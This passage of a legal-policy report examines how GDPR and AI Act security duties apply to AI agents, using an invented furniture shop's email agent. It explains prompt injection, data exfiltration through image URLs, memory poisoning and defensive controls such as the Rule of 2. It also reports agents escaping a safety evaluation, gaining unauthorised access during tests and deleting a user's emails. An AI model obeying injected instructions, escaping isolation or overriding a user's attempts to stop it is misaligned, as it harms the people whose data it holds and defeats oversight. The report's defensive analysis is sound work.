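Fraser and Bello y Villarino worry more about who decides which risks are acceptable. Providers have a commercial interest in finding their own risks acceptable, and if they look to industry practice instead, that practice may change for commercial reasons. In January 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, to keep up with OpenAI. Technical standards may help, but the people who write them are mostly from industry and have little experience with fundamental rights. They have nevertheless been given the job of defining acceptable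 residual risk, which StandICT.eu describes as a key task in the planned harmonised standard on AI risk management. A harmonised standard gives a presumption of compliance once the EU's Official Journal has cited it.

### When the best available control often fails

The outdated web shop in Lower Saxony had a problem with a known solution: programmers can mark whatever a visitor types so that the database cannot run it as a command. There is no equally dependable way to stop a language model from treating a customer's text as an instruction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the furniture shop buys the best filter on the market, and it catches nine out of ten emails containing hidden instructions. If 50 such emails arrive in a year, about five get through, and one of those causes a leak.

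The shop can argue that it did all it could, and under the Bulgarian judgment the leak alone does not prove otherwise. Article 32 refers to the state of the art, and it would be strange to judge the shop against a filter that nobody sells. Teichmann makes a similar point about the AI Act: if nobody yet knows how to solve a problem, the provider might argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable and therefore acceptable until somebody does. Strict requirements can also do harm. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that the AI systems with the greatest social value, such as those that improve medical triage, may also be the riskiest because they work where the stakes are high. If every unsolved weakness kept a system out of use, patients would lose those benefits.

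The opposing argument is that the shop decided how much damage a failure could do. It bought the best filter, but it could also have limited the agent to one customer record per email. That limit is cheap and available, and it works even when the filter fails. Five successful attacks would then expose at most five records, whereas without the limit the first attack could expose 50,000. If no limit made the agent safe enough, the shop could have kept its staff answering the emails.

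Teichmann's remark about unsolved problems also helps the shop less than it seems to, because the example there is a very rare condition that might cause a power cut, whereas this filter fails every few months. In the same article, Teichmann writes that nobody should deploy a high-risk system if even state-of-the-art measures cannot reduce its residual risk to an acceptable level. Fraser and Bello y Villarino agree that reducing a risk as far as feasible is not enough if the remaining risk is intolerable relative to the system's benefits.

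The two-stage test in the Bulgarian judgment supports the second argument, though the judgment does not settle the dispute. The first stage concerns the risks that "the processing concerned" creates, and the shop chose that processing when it gave the agent its access. Unlike a tax agency, which has to hold data on millions of people, a shop has no legal duty to let software read its mail. The state of the art is only one factor at the second stage, and the judgment does not make it an upper limit on what a controller must do.

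Article 36 of the GDPR provides a stronger reason. A controller must carry out an impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. If the assessment shows that the risk would remain high, the controller must consult the data protection authority before starting the processing. The preamble describes this as a case where the controller cannot mitigate a high risk by appropriate measures "in terms of available technology and costs of implementation", which is almost exactly the case of the weak filter. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and it can also use its other powers, including a ban on the processing.

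The duty to consult the authority is hard to reconcile with the idea that doing one's best is always enough, or that a high residual risk always rules out a system, because either rule would leave the authority nothing to decide. The controller may have a good case for going ahead, but it cannot decide that alone. If the shop's assessment showed a high residual risk and the shop started anyway without consulting, it would have infringed Article 36 even before the leak, and its own assessment would prove it.

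Article 9(3) of the AI Act limits the risks that a provider must manage to those it can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. A provider that designs an agent decides what the agent can open and send, so it can reduce the harm from prompt injection even if it cannot prevent the attack. This weakens any claim that prompt injection is outside Article 9 because it has no solution. Accepting that claim would also reward providers for selling agents that nobody can secure.

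For most agents, then, the argument for less access is stronger. An organisation can convincingly claim that it did all it could only after it has limited the agent's access to what the task needs. Some tasks need broad access. A hospital's triage agent, for example, may have to read complete medical records, and narrower permissions would make it useless or even dangerous. The hospital then has to show that the benefit to patients justifies the remaining risk and that no safer method would provide the same benefit. It should make this argument to the authority before using the agent with patients.

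### Why large fines shrink

Proportionality has had its most visible effect on penalties. Article 83 of the GDPR requires every fine to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. These aims can conflict, because a fine that deters a large company may be excessive for a minor infringement.

Germany's federal data protection authority, BfDI (2019), fined 1&1 €9.55 million for its weak call-centre checks. A customer's former partner had obtained his new telephone number by posing as his wife and giving his name and date of birth, and then used the number to harass him. DZ CompliancePartner (2021) calculates that the fine could have reached €72.6 million, 2% of the company's 2018 turnover of €3.63 billion, and reports that the authority stayed in the lower part of the range because 1&1 had cooperated.

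On 11 November 2020 the Regional Court of Bonn confirmed the infringement but reduced the fine to €900,000. According to Clifford Chance, the court objected to the German authorities' method of calculating fines, which relied heavily on turnover. The court thought the method worked for infringements of medium gravity but produced fines that were too high for minor infringements by large companies and too low for serious infringements by small ones. It held that turnover matters less than the gravity and duration of the infringement, the type of data and the degree of responsibility, which Article 83 lists among the relevant factors.

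The court considered the infringement minor. There had been one known case of misuse, the data were not sensitive, and 1&1 had not acted intentionally. The company had also cooperated and introduced a PIN for callers. Its wish to be customer-friendly counted in its favour too, although that wish had not excused the weak checks. Both sides withdrew their appeals, so the judgment is final.

On the day of the ruling, BfDI (2020) emphasised that the court had confirmed the infringement and the company's liability. LfD Niedersachsen accepted that the circumstances of each case would now matter more, but insisted that turnover remains an essential factor because fines must also deter large companies.

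No court reduced British Airways' fine, although the case is often mentioned alongside 1&1. In July 2019 the ICO announced that it intended to fine the airline £183.39 million, about 1.5% of its worldwide turnover, according to Orrick's *Exemplary and Record-Breaking* (2020). It imposed only one fine, of £20 million, on 16 October 2020. IBB Law's *£20m fine for British Airways data breach* explains that the ICO had considered the airline's objections and the effects of Covid-19. The pandemic had nothing to do with the quality of the airline's security in 2018, so the lower figure is poor evidence that the ICO had come to think better of that security.

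| Case | First figure | Final figure | Reduction | Who reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1&1 | €9.55 million fine | €900,000 | 91% | Court |
| British Airways | £183.39 million proposal | £20 million | 89% | ICO |
| Deutsche Wohnen | €14.4 million fine | €900,000, not final in June 2026 | 94% | Court |
| Capita | £45 million proposal | £14 million | 69% | ICO, before a settlement |

All four organisations paid or face far less than the first figure, but all four were still found to have infringed the law. An organisation also cannot count on a reduction. These cases are well known because the first figures were so large, and Morele.net's fine in Poland rose when the authority decided the case again.

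The court's reasoning in the 1&1 case matters more for AI agents than the percentage. LfD Niedersachsen explains that the court was lenient because the weak checks carried no danger of releasing sensitive data on a large scale. A caller could get only one customer's details at a time. The shop could ask for similar leniency if its agent can open only one record per email. It could not make that argument if the agent can open all 50,000 records, even if the only leak so far was one telephone number.

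## Which controls on AI agents do authorities already expect?

Earlier fines show fairly well how an authority would treat an agent that can open 50,000 customer records, but much less about how it would judge controls designed for agents, such as separate memories or a limit on the number of steps. The best evidence on these controls is the guidance that data protection authorities have published since January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but an inspector is likely to start from it. An organisation can hardly argue that it could not have known about a control that an authority has described in public.

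The most detailed text is the 71-page guide that Spain's AEPD published in February 2026, which covers how agents work, what can go wrong and what an organisation can do about it. The agency describes the guide as an introductory study that does not claim to be complete. It presents most of the measures as options and does not rule on any case. It also warns against "security theatre", meaning the accumulation of measures that nobody has shown to serve a purpose. The furniture shop would not comply just by adopting everything in the guide, and it could leave out many measures if it could explain why its agent did not need them.

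### How much autonomy an agent may have

The AEPD is unusually firm that the controller must decide how independently an agent may act, separately for each use, and that the decision must be justified, evidence-based and documented. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 500 old emails and the agent gets only two delivery dates wrong. The shop might then let the agent answer questions about deliveries on its own, but only draft replies to complaints about injuries. Its file on the decision would contain the test results, the date and the name of the person who decided. The shop needs this file before anything goes wrong, because the controller has to prove that its security was appropriate.

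An organisation can collect such evidence gradually. The agency suggests starting with low-risk tasks, or with an observation mode in which the agent first observes how staff work. An organisation can also choose a system that similar organisations already use and ask them about their incidents. Bringing in an agent changes the nature of the processing, so the shop must reassess its risks even if the agent does the same job an employee did before. Whether the shop also needs a full impact assessment depends on the use.

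Earlier tests prove little once the supplier has changed the model, so the AEPD recommends "golden tests", a fixed set of inputs with known correct results that the organisation runs again after every change. It also wants organisations to control when an update goes live and to be able to return to the previous version. An organisation that rents its agent may be unable to do either, and the agency acknowledges that online suppliers often change their terms unilaterally and their products without notice. Where the consequences for people are serious, it expects the customer to do more than rely on the contract, for example by testing the service and studying incidents that other customers have reported.

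### The Rule of 2

The guide's most specific test for an agent's design is the "Rule of 2". It comes from browser security, where developers formulated it in 2021, and several authors, including Meta, have since adapted it to AI agents. The AEPD presents it as a minimum that an organisation should never fall below. It concerns three properties of an agent:

1. It processes input that nobody has checked, such as emails from strangers.
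2. It can reach sensitive information.
3. It acts without human supervision.

An agent may have two of these properties but not all three. For example, the agency says an organisation should not allow an agent that answers email automatically if it accepts any message, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and can reply or change files by itself. The table applies the permitted combinations to the furniture shop.

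| What the agent has | What it must lack | How the shop could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input and sensitive data | Unsupervised action | It reads emails and opens records, but an employee approves every reply |
| Sensitive data and unsupervised action | Unchecked input | It sends delivery reminders from the shop's own database and never reads incoming mail |
| Unchecked input and unsupervised action | Sensitive data | It answers general questions about returns and cannot open any records |

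The rule works because an attacker can steal data through prompt injection only if the agent reads text from the attacker, has access to private data and can send that data out. If the agent that reads the sofa email cannot open records, the attacker gets none of them, even if the model follows the hidden instruction.

An agent can also leak data without sending an email. The AEPD describes an attack in which the agent tries to load an image from the attacker's server and puts stolen data into the image's web address, which the attacker then reads in the server's log. An employee who approved every outgoing email would never see this, so the shop would also have to block connections to unknown servers. The agency also counts changes to the agent's long-term memory as actions, because a false entry can influence what the agent does weeks later.

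The shop's original agent, which had access to the whole customer database, clearly breaks the rule. It is less clear whether the shop could keep automatic replies by limiting the agent to the record of the person writing. The agent in the email example has access "without restriction", which suggests that narrowing that access could be enough. But the agency wants agents that combine unchecked input with automatic action to have no access to sensitive information or personal data, and even a single delivery address is personal data.

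The less strict reading makes more sense for the shop. If the agent can open only the sender's record, a hidden instruction can reveal only what the sender is entitled to know. This protection works only if the shop knows who the sender is, and an email address is easy to fake. A shop that trusted an email's "from" line would make much the same mistake as 1&1's call centre made with names and dates of birth. The shop could instead send the reply only to the address already in the customer's record, or ask customers to log in first.

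The shop could also divide the work between two programs. The first would read the email without access to any records and pass on only an order number and one of ten permitted categories. The second would look up the order without access to the email. This fits the AEPD's advice to separate data strictly from instructions and to use rigid formats when an agent calls a tool. The system would be somewhat less flexible, because a customer whose problem fits none of the ten categories would have to wait for an employee.

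The agency recognises that the rule is only a starting point. It covers cybersecurity but not other duties under the GDPR, such as using accurate data. An agent could comply with the rule and still recommend refusing a customer instalments because of a debt she paid off years ago.

### When a person has to approve

For many businesses, the easiest way to satisfy the Rule of 2 will be to have an employee approve the agent's actions. The AEPD recommends approval for high-impact actions, such as changing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, among which it counts payments, permanent deletion and sending communications. It also mentions unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the agent's job or picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases.

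Approval protects nobody if the employee clicks "yes" every time. According to the guide, the person needs training, independence from pressure, the authority to change the result, and enough information and time for each decision. The agency also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's proposal, so it asks for regular audits of whether the supervision works. The shop could put twenty faulty drafts a month into the queue and count how many the employee stops. If she stops six, the approval step is weak, and the shop must give her more time or the agent less access.

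Organisations may blame the employee for the other fourteen. The AEPD lists among the threats that managers hold the supervisor responsible for a failure and overlook the design that made it possible. A supervisor's duties should be clearly assigned and limited, and they do not replace the controller's own care in choosing and designing the system. An employee with ten seconds per email cannot make up for an agent with access to everything. For processes that greatly affect people's rights, the agency suggests that two people check the result independently.

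French officials take a similar view of what counts as human involvement. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), by France's data protection authority (CNIL) and its advisory council on AI (CIANum), discusses Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. The two bodies interpret the CJEU's December 2023 SCHUFA judgment, on credit scores, as requiring human involvement that is real and influences the outcome, so a purely formal approval would not be enough. If the shop's agent refuses instalments and an employee approves every refusal without reading it, an authority could treat the decision as fully automated.

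### Access, tools and memory

The guide contains more advice on limiting what an agent can access than on any method of controlling the model's own behavior. The basic principle is least privilege. The AEPD adds refinements that matter when software can use its own login thousands of times a day. Elevated permissions should expire, an agent should pass its rights to another agent only in predefined cases, and a person should approve risky changes to how the system checks identities.

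The agency also recommends keeping a list of approved tools, including internal databases and outside services, that records each tool's version and how far the organisation trusts it. The list prevents the agent from calling services that are dangerous or that don't exist, since a language model can invent a service's name. For each use, the agent should have access only to the listed tools it needs. For instance, an agent that looks up regulations doesn't need the internet if the organisation keeps an up-to-date collection of them.

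Data minimisation, the GDPR's principle that an organisation may process only the data it needs, can apply to every step of an agent's task. An agent needs the recipient's name to send an email but not to check its spelling, and it has no reason to analyse the text when sending it. In another of the AEPD's examples, an agent has to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could ask the organiser about that one employee instead of downloading the entire list. A person could also make the mistake of downloading the whole list, and in both cases the remedy is to design the task and the instructions better.

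Memory has no close equivalent in the older security cases. An agent may store how it dealt with one complaint to answer the next one better. If the shop keeps all complaints in one memory, a customer could use a cleverly worded question to extract details of somebody else's injury. The AEPD therefore recommends separating memory by purpose, case or user, and setting strict deadlines for deletion. For risky tasks, the organisation can switch off long-term memory, which also prevents a hidden instruction from persisting there. The agency points out that this is different from telling the agent to ignore stored data, because the agent might still use them.

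CNIL and its partner similarly recommend that each agent have its own isolated memory, without automatic access to other agents' memories. They also suggest ways to enforce deletion, such as limiting the memory's size or making entries expire automatically. Their example is a user who deletes a sensitive file from a shared folder and cannot tell whether the agent has kept a copy. The shop would face the same problem if a customer asked it to erase her data. Deleting her record from the database would not be enough if the agent's memory still included details of her divorce.

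### Logs, limits and ways back

The AEPD wants organisations to be able to trace where data came from, what each step did with it and which outside services received it. It also recommends that they go beyond an ordinary access log and be able to repeat a decision, which means recording the inputs, the data exchanged between steps and the settings that control the model's randomness. The shop could then test whether an agent that had leaked an address would do so again under the same conditions.

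Detailed logs create a privacy problem, because they fill up with customers' data and can reveal how each employee works. The agency's solution is to keep the full record in one place, under the organisation's own rules, while shared components such as the language model store only the origin and type of each request. Records should expire, and pseudonyms can replace employees' names. An organisation therefore has to log enough to detect abnormal behaviour without making unnecessary copies of personal data. CNIL criticised France Travail because its logs were inadequate for detecting such behaviour, but a shop that kept every email in five logs would create five more places from which data could leak.

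Step limits and "circuit breakers" stop an agent automatically. A step limit might end any task after 30 actions. A circuit breaker reacts to a pattern, such as an endless loop or an attempt to open large numbers of records. The AEPD suggests similar controls on outgoing data, so that nobody can send data in bulk without an express action by the user. These controls are simple and would also have helped against mass downloads like the one alleged at Boulanger.

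An agent with automatic limits still needs a stop function that people can use. CNIL and CIANum recommend giving users an emergency stop button. They cite an employee of a large technology company whose agent deleted many of her work emails while she struggled to stop it remotely. The shop should therefore test whether an employee can stop the agent mid-task from wherever they are.

Organisations can also make some actions reversible. If an agent is allowed to change addresses in the customer database, the shop can keep the old address and restore it with one command. The AEPD asks organisations to assess whether they need this, and to plan who does what when an agent fails. Reversibility does little against leaks, so it can supplement approval but not replace it.

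Isolation limits the damage if the other controls fail. Under the strictest form, the agent runs in a closed environment with only the data and connections it needs for its task. The agency describes isolating the agent's tools as a common intermediate solution and says the degree of isolation should depend on the risk.

### What other authorities add

The Spanish and French recommendations overlap heavily, and neither is binding. Norton Rose Fulbright's *La CNIL et le Conseil de l’IA et du numérique publient une* describes the French text as an exploratory note dated 20 July 2026. The note's most useful addition is a way to decide where approval is necessary. An organisation should classify the actions an agent can take in each connected service by risk, based on whether an action reads, changes or deletes data or sends it elsewhere, and whether it concerns someone's health or finances,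 which the shop could do in an afternoon with a spreadsheet.

The French note also recommends filters that recognise suspicious requests, but states that no method is infallible. It suggests applying the filters every time an agent calls a language model, because a hidden instruction may arrive during a task, after the user's original request has passed the check.

The UK ICO's report came first, on 8 January 2026, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). It describes a poorly implemented agent as one that has no clear purpose, is connected to databases it does not need, or lacks measures to secure its access, monitor or stop it, or control where it passes information. This list matches what the ICO penalised at Capita, where accounts had excessive rights and people responded too slowly. The ICO's central finding is that an agent's architecture affects how the law applies to it, so choices about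 data, tools and controls "really matter".

Inside Privacy points out that the ICO does not regard the report as guidance or formal regulatory expectations. A company could object if the ICO treated the list as a rule, but the ICO would have little need to do so, because it could rely on the law behind the Capita decision. The ICO also lists "agentic controls" among the opportunities for innovation, which suggests that it does not think there is yet a finished set of products that every organisation should have bought. In its announcement, the ICO (2026) promised to monitor developments throughout the year and to work with developers and users of agents so that they know what the law requires.

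The Dutch authority has been blunter about one particular kind of agent. In February 2026 it warned against agents like OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's computer and can open emails, files and online accounts without prior approval. MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the authority called such an agent a "Trojan horse" and urged users and companies to keep it off sensitive systems. A company that ignored this warning and then had a leak would find it hard to show that it had considered the risks. The warning matters less for an agent with narrow permissions and an approval step, because the authority was worried about the lack of such limits.

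Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, reviews its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. The authority influences products mainly before they reach the European market, when it tries to identify serious risks with companies that take part voluntarily. This can prevent harm more effectively than a fine, but it produces few public decisions, so a furniture shop that later rents a product may never find out what the authority told the company it considers adequate. The review's chapters on AI technologies cover subjects such as transparency, data minimisation and automated decisions, but none deals specifically with security.

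The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) describes one result of such talks, which became public on 4 December 2026. Several companies had planned to train their AI models on private messages that agents or similar tools had read. The authority told them that this would breach the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. The authority was especially concerned about the other people in these conversations, who probably don't know that an agent is reading what they write.

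The statement is about training, not permissions or logs, so it is weak evidence of which security controls the Irish authority expects. Customers who write to the shop about an injury are also unlikely to know where the agent's supplier sends their words, so the shop should make sure that the supplier does not train models on its mail. It should also find out whether a setting prevents such training or only the contract forbids it. The authority is still discussing other questions about agents with the companies.

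There is less guidance at EU level. In July, CNIL and CIANum expected the EDPB and the European Commission to publish joint guidelines by the end of 2026 on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. They only suggested that the EDPB might later write recommendations specifically for agents. Until it does, a company operating in ten countries has to combine national texts that largely agree on access, monitoring and stopping but differ greatly in detail.

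### The first breach by an agent notified in Spain

On 14 September 2026 the Spanish authority announced that, for the first time, an organisation had reported a data breach in which the attacker used an AI agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* that the agent first searched generic files for weaknesses and then logged in. It then searched the application for flaws by itself and found one that let it open invoices and change personal data. The authority did not name the organisation or the model, which it described only as well known.

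These facts come from the organisation's own notification, and the authority still had to analyse them. Its deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, cautioned that a single notification does not establish a trend (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*). He added that using a model for an attack does not mean that anyone broke into the model or that its provider designed it for crime.

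The case is therefore about defending an organisation against other people's agents. It does not show whether an organisation's controls on its own agents are adequate. A company with no agents could have suffered the same breach, and the Rule of 2 would not have helped it.

It may still change what "appropriate" means for ordinary security. *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado* (Vázquez Paredes, 2026) reports the authority's view that AI creates no new threats but makes known techniques faster, larger in scale and more adaptable. Pérez Bes wants risk analyses to mention AI-supported attacks explicitly, because a general reference to malware or unauthorised access is no longer enough. He also wants organisations to review their response times, since procedures designed for manual attacks may be too slow against an agent that tests several systems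 at once. Capita's intruder took over an administrator account in less than five hours. In 2025 the ICO still considered a one-hour target for answering alerts reasonable, but that target may soon look slow if an agent can take over such an account in minutes.

Two other incidents are more relevant to how an organisation controls its own agents. Markovic reports that an agent broke out of an internal safety evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which disclosed the breach in July. Around the same time, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had left the test environment connected to the open internet. Since a leading AI developer made a mistake with isolation, one of the oldest controls in computing, an authority would have good reason to ask a furniture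 shop when it last tested whether its agent was properly isolated.

### Technical guidance and test results

Technical bodies recommend broadly the same controls as data protection authorities, partly because the authorities read their work. The AEPD cites a 2025 catalogue of threats to agents and countermeasures from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. It also cites a 2018 paper on autonomous agents from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and Singapore's governance framework for agents. The agreement between these texts is therefore weaker evidence for the controls than it would be if each body had reached its recommendations independently.

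National cybersecurity agencies have also published advice. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre has written a guide to the use of AI by attackers, which, according to Markovic, recommends stronger basic controls, faster repair of weaknesses, better protection of identities, closer oversight of suppliers and better governance of agents. Nearly all of this would have been good advice before agents existed. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that organisations may never be able to prevent prompt injection as reliably as they can prevent attackers from slipping commands into a database, and advised them to limit the damage instead.

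Published tests of resistance to prompt injection support that advice, but their figures depend on which attacks the testers used. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the standards agency NIST, reported on tests of an agent built on one of Anthropic's models. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new attack the testers developed succeeded in 81%. That model is long out of date, so neither number describes a current product. The gap still matters because a supplier could truthfully have advertised a failure rate of 11%, although a determined attacker would have succeeded most of the time.

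The same caution applies to the shop's monthly test emails. As golden tests, they can show that a defence has become worse since last month, but not how the agent would cope with someone who studies its replies and adjusts the next attempt. To test that, the shop or its supplier would have to hire testers who are free to invent new attacks. Even if an attack works only once in a hundred tries, someone who can send a thousand free emails will probably succeed, unless the shop notices the first few dozen.

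Limits on access are easier to test. An auditor can log in with the agent's account and try to open a second customer's record, and the result doesn't depend on how cleverly someone has worded an email.

### Which controls are settled?

The grades in the next table are this report's judgement, based on this guidance and the earlier fines. No authority has issued these grades. "Settled" controls are ones that organisations have long used in ordinary systems and that authorities clearly expect for agents too. "Emerging" controls have support from at least one authority and a plausible mechanism, but little or no record in enforcement. "Unproven" controls are ones that nobody has shown to work reliably enough to depend on.

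| Control | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access limited to the task | Settled | Authorities have fined organisations for excessive access, and it is easy to test |
| Logs, and monitoring with someone to respond | Settled | Their absence or failure is the most common finding in the older cases |
| Isolation | Settled | It is a long-established method, though configuration errors can defeat it |
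| Stop function | Settled | British and French authorities expect it, and Capita shows the cost of stopping an intruder late |
| Approved list of tools | Emerging | It extends an old method, but an agent's needs are harder to predict |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Emerging | Spain and France recommend it, but its value depends on the person |
| Separate memory with deletion dates | Emerging | Spain and France recommend it, and ordinary systems offer few precedents |
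| Step limits and circuit breakers | Emerging | They are simple, but nobody has agreed on the right thresholds |
| Rule of 2 | Emerging | The logic is strong, but its treatment of narrow access is unclear |
| Filters against hidden instructions | Unproven | Attackers can adapt to them |
| Agents that monitor other agents | Unproven | The monitoring agent may misread the same text |
| Exact repetition of a decision | Unproven | The supplier may change the model or withhold its settings |

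An authority could rely on a settled control with almost no explanation. If the shop's agent has access to the whole database for no reason, the inspector can cite Capita, France Travail and three authorities' texts on agents. For an emerging control, the inspector would have to explain why this agent needed it. The need for separate memory would be easy to explain if the agent handles injury complaints, but difficult if it only answers questions about opening hours.

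Unproven controls can still be worth having. A filter that stops most hidden instructions leaves fewer attacks for the other controls to withstand, and it may be cheap. An authority would probably not fine a shop just for using a different filter, or none, if the agent could do little harm. It would be much more critical of a shop that gave its agent broad access and relied on the filter to make this safe.

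Approval is the hardest control to grade because none of the authorities says how many of an agent's replies an employee can check properly. Businesses have long required a second signature on large payments, but signing five payments a day is a different job from confirming hundreds of replies, nearly all of them correct. Until there is better evidence, the shop's own audit results will probably count for more than having an approval button in its procedure.

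## How does the AI Act's test differ from the GDPR's?

The fines and most of the guidance described so far rest on data protection law. From 2 December 2027, an organisation that uses an agent for a high-risk purpose such as credit scoring will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements. With narrow exceptions, the amended Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so an agent that passes one test can still fail the other.

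The furniture shop's mail agent is not high-risk. But suppose the shop also rents the software company's agent for deciding which customers may pay in instalments. The software company is then the provider of a high-risk system, and the shop is its deployer.

### The wording side by side

| Provision | Who must act | Key words | What the controls are measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 32 (security) | Controller and processor | "a level of security appropriate to the risk" | The risk to people, considering the state of the art, cost and context |
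| AI Act Article 9 (risk management) | Provider | Residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable" | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| AI Act Article 14 (human oversight) | Provider | "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" | The same risks, and how independently the system acts |
| AI Act Article 15 (performance and security) | Provider | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | The system's purpose and the relevant risks |
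| AI Act Article 26(1) (use) | Deployer | "appropriate technical and organisational measures" | The provider's instructions for use |
| AI Act Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | Provider of the model | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Risks on a European scale |

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended dozens of provisions but left these five articles of the AI Act unchanged, as the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

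The word "appropriate" appears in three rows of the table and means something different in each. Article 14 uses "commensurate" instead and is the only provision in the table that mentions autonomy. An agent that refuses credit by itself therefore needs stronger oversight than a program that only recommends a refusal, even if both work from the same data. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

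Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. A hidden instruction in a credit application is such an attempt, although the article does not mention prompt injection by name.

### Judging a product before anything goes wrong

Most GDPR security cases begin with a leak, although the duty to secure data applies from the first day and authorities have sometimes acted without a leak. Under the AI Act, before the software company may sell its credit agent in the EU, it must check the agent against the requirements, write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and declare that the agent conforms. An agent that nobody can stop would fail this test even if it had never made a wrong decision.

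Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act does not require regulatory approval before an agent is sold and calls for an external assessment only in limited circumstances. The company that wants to sell the agent is therefore usually the first to judge it.

However, the Act makes the company produce evidence that an authority can use later. Under Article 9, the provider must test its system against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand. Suppose the software company wrote in January that at most 2% of the agent's decisions may be wrong, and its tests in March showed 5%. If it sold the agent anyway, an authority could rely on those two figures without having to work out what a careful company would have done. This also reduces the risk of judging the company with hindsight. But if the company had set its threshold at 10%, the authority would still have to decide whether that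 was acceptable for credit decisions.

The duty continues after the sale, when the provider must take account of what it learns from monitoring the system in use. The amended Act gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template.

### Harms that involve no leak

Article 32 of the GDPR protects personal data against loss, alteration and unauthorised access or disclosure. The credit agent could refuse women more often than men with the same income and payment record without leaking anything, so Article 32 would not apply, though other GDPR provisions might. The AI Act treats discrimination as a risk to a fundamental right, so Article 9 requires the provider to manage it.

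The Act can also apply when no personal data are processed, for example to an agent that controls part of a town's water supply and could cut off a hospital.

This limits what the older cases can predict. Narrow permissions stop the credit agent from opening records it does not need, but they do not prevent an unfair decision based on the right record. The provider needs other controls for that, such as tests that compare the agent's decisions on men and women in similar circumstances. Data protection authorities have fined many organisations for excessive access, but the security decisions discussed so far do not establish how small the difference in refusals between men and women must be.

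Article 27 requires the shop, as the deployer of a high-risk system that assesses creditworthiness, to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The amended article allows the shop to refer to its GDPR impact assessment or include the relevant parts. Gardhouse and colleagues think this duty suits agents badly, because the assessment is done once or periodically and an agent's behaviour may change in the meantime. They also note that many comparable uses, such as managing employees, do not trigger the duty.

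The AI Act's test may be narrower for AI in regulated products. Under the amended Act, the Commission can limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The Omnibus also moved machinery into the group of products that the AI Act leaves largely to their own safety laws. An agent that runs a packing machine may therefore face a different test from one that decides on credit.

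### Following the manual

Article 26(1) of the AI Act borrows the phrase "appropriate technical and organisational measures" from the GDPR but gives the measures a different purpose, so the GDPR's cases don't apply directly to deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must take these measures "to ensure they use such systems in accordance with the instructions for use". The GDPR requires a business to consider what could go wrong and what would prevent it, whereas Article 26(1) requires it to find out what the instructions require and make sure that its staff follow them.

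Suppose the manual says that a trained employee must review every refusal above €1,000. The shop follows this rule, but the agent treats people with smaller applications unfairly. The shop has probably complied with Article 26(1). It could still breach Article 26(5) if it had reason to think the agent presented a risk and did not suspend the agent.

A shop might ignore the manual but have a different control that works equally well. The ICO was willing to accept an equivalent to tiered administrator accounts at Capita, because Article 32 of the UK GDPR requires a level of security rather than a particular method. Article 26(1) of the AI Act leaves less room for substitutes, because even an effective one departs from the instructions. A shop that wants to depart from the manual should ask the provider to change it.

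Gardhouse and colleagues go further and argue that deployers do not have to carry out the oversight measures at all. In their view, the provider must design the system so that it can be overseen and explain the measures, while the deployer only has to assign competent people, watch the system and suspend it if a risk appears. This reading seems too narrow. The provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures, so a duty to follow the instructions should include them. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources to implement the measures the provider has indicated, which suggests that implementing them is not optional.

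Their criticism is stronger where the manual is poor. If the manual only tells the shop to supervise the agent carefully, Article 26(1) adds almost nothing. The main failure is then the provider's, which matters because an authority has to know whom to fine. The GDPR partly makes up for the weakness of Article 26(1), because the shop remains the controller and has to protect its customers' data whatever the manual says.

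### The model underneath

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to the shop or the software company. These are the most capable models, and they could cause harm on a large scale. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as having systemic risk.

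A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet these duties. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it treats loss of control as a systemic risk and lists the ability to evade human oversight as one source of it. However, the code contains little about controlling agents. It mentions ways to identify agents and monitor incidents but does not require them, and it does not discuss model-level emergency stops. An authority could use Article 55 to examine whether a model's developer had looked for dangerous behaviour, but the article would hardly help it decide whether the shop's credit agent had the right permissions.

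The software company still depends on the developer for information about the model. Under the amended Article 25(4), the two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the software company needs to comply, and a breach of this duty can now lead to a fine. The agreement could require the developer to give advance notice of a new model version, so that the software company can repeat its tests before the new version affects the shop's customers.

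### Standards that could replace open judgement

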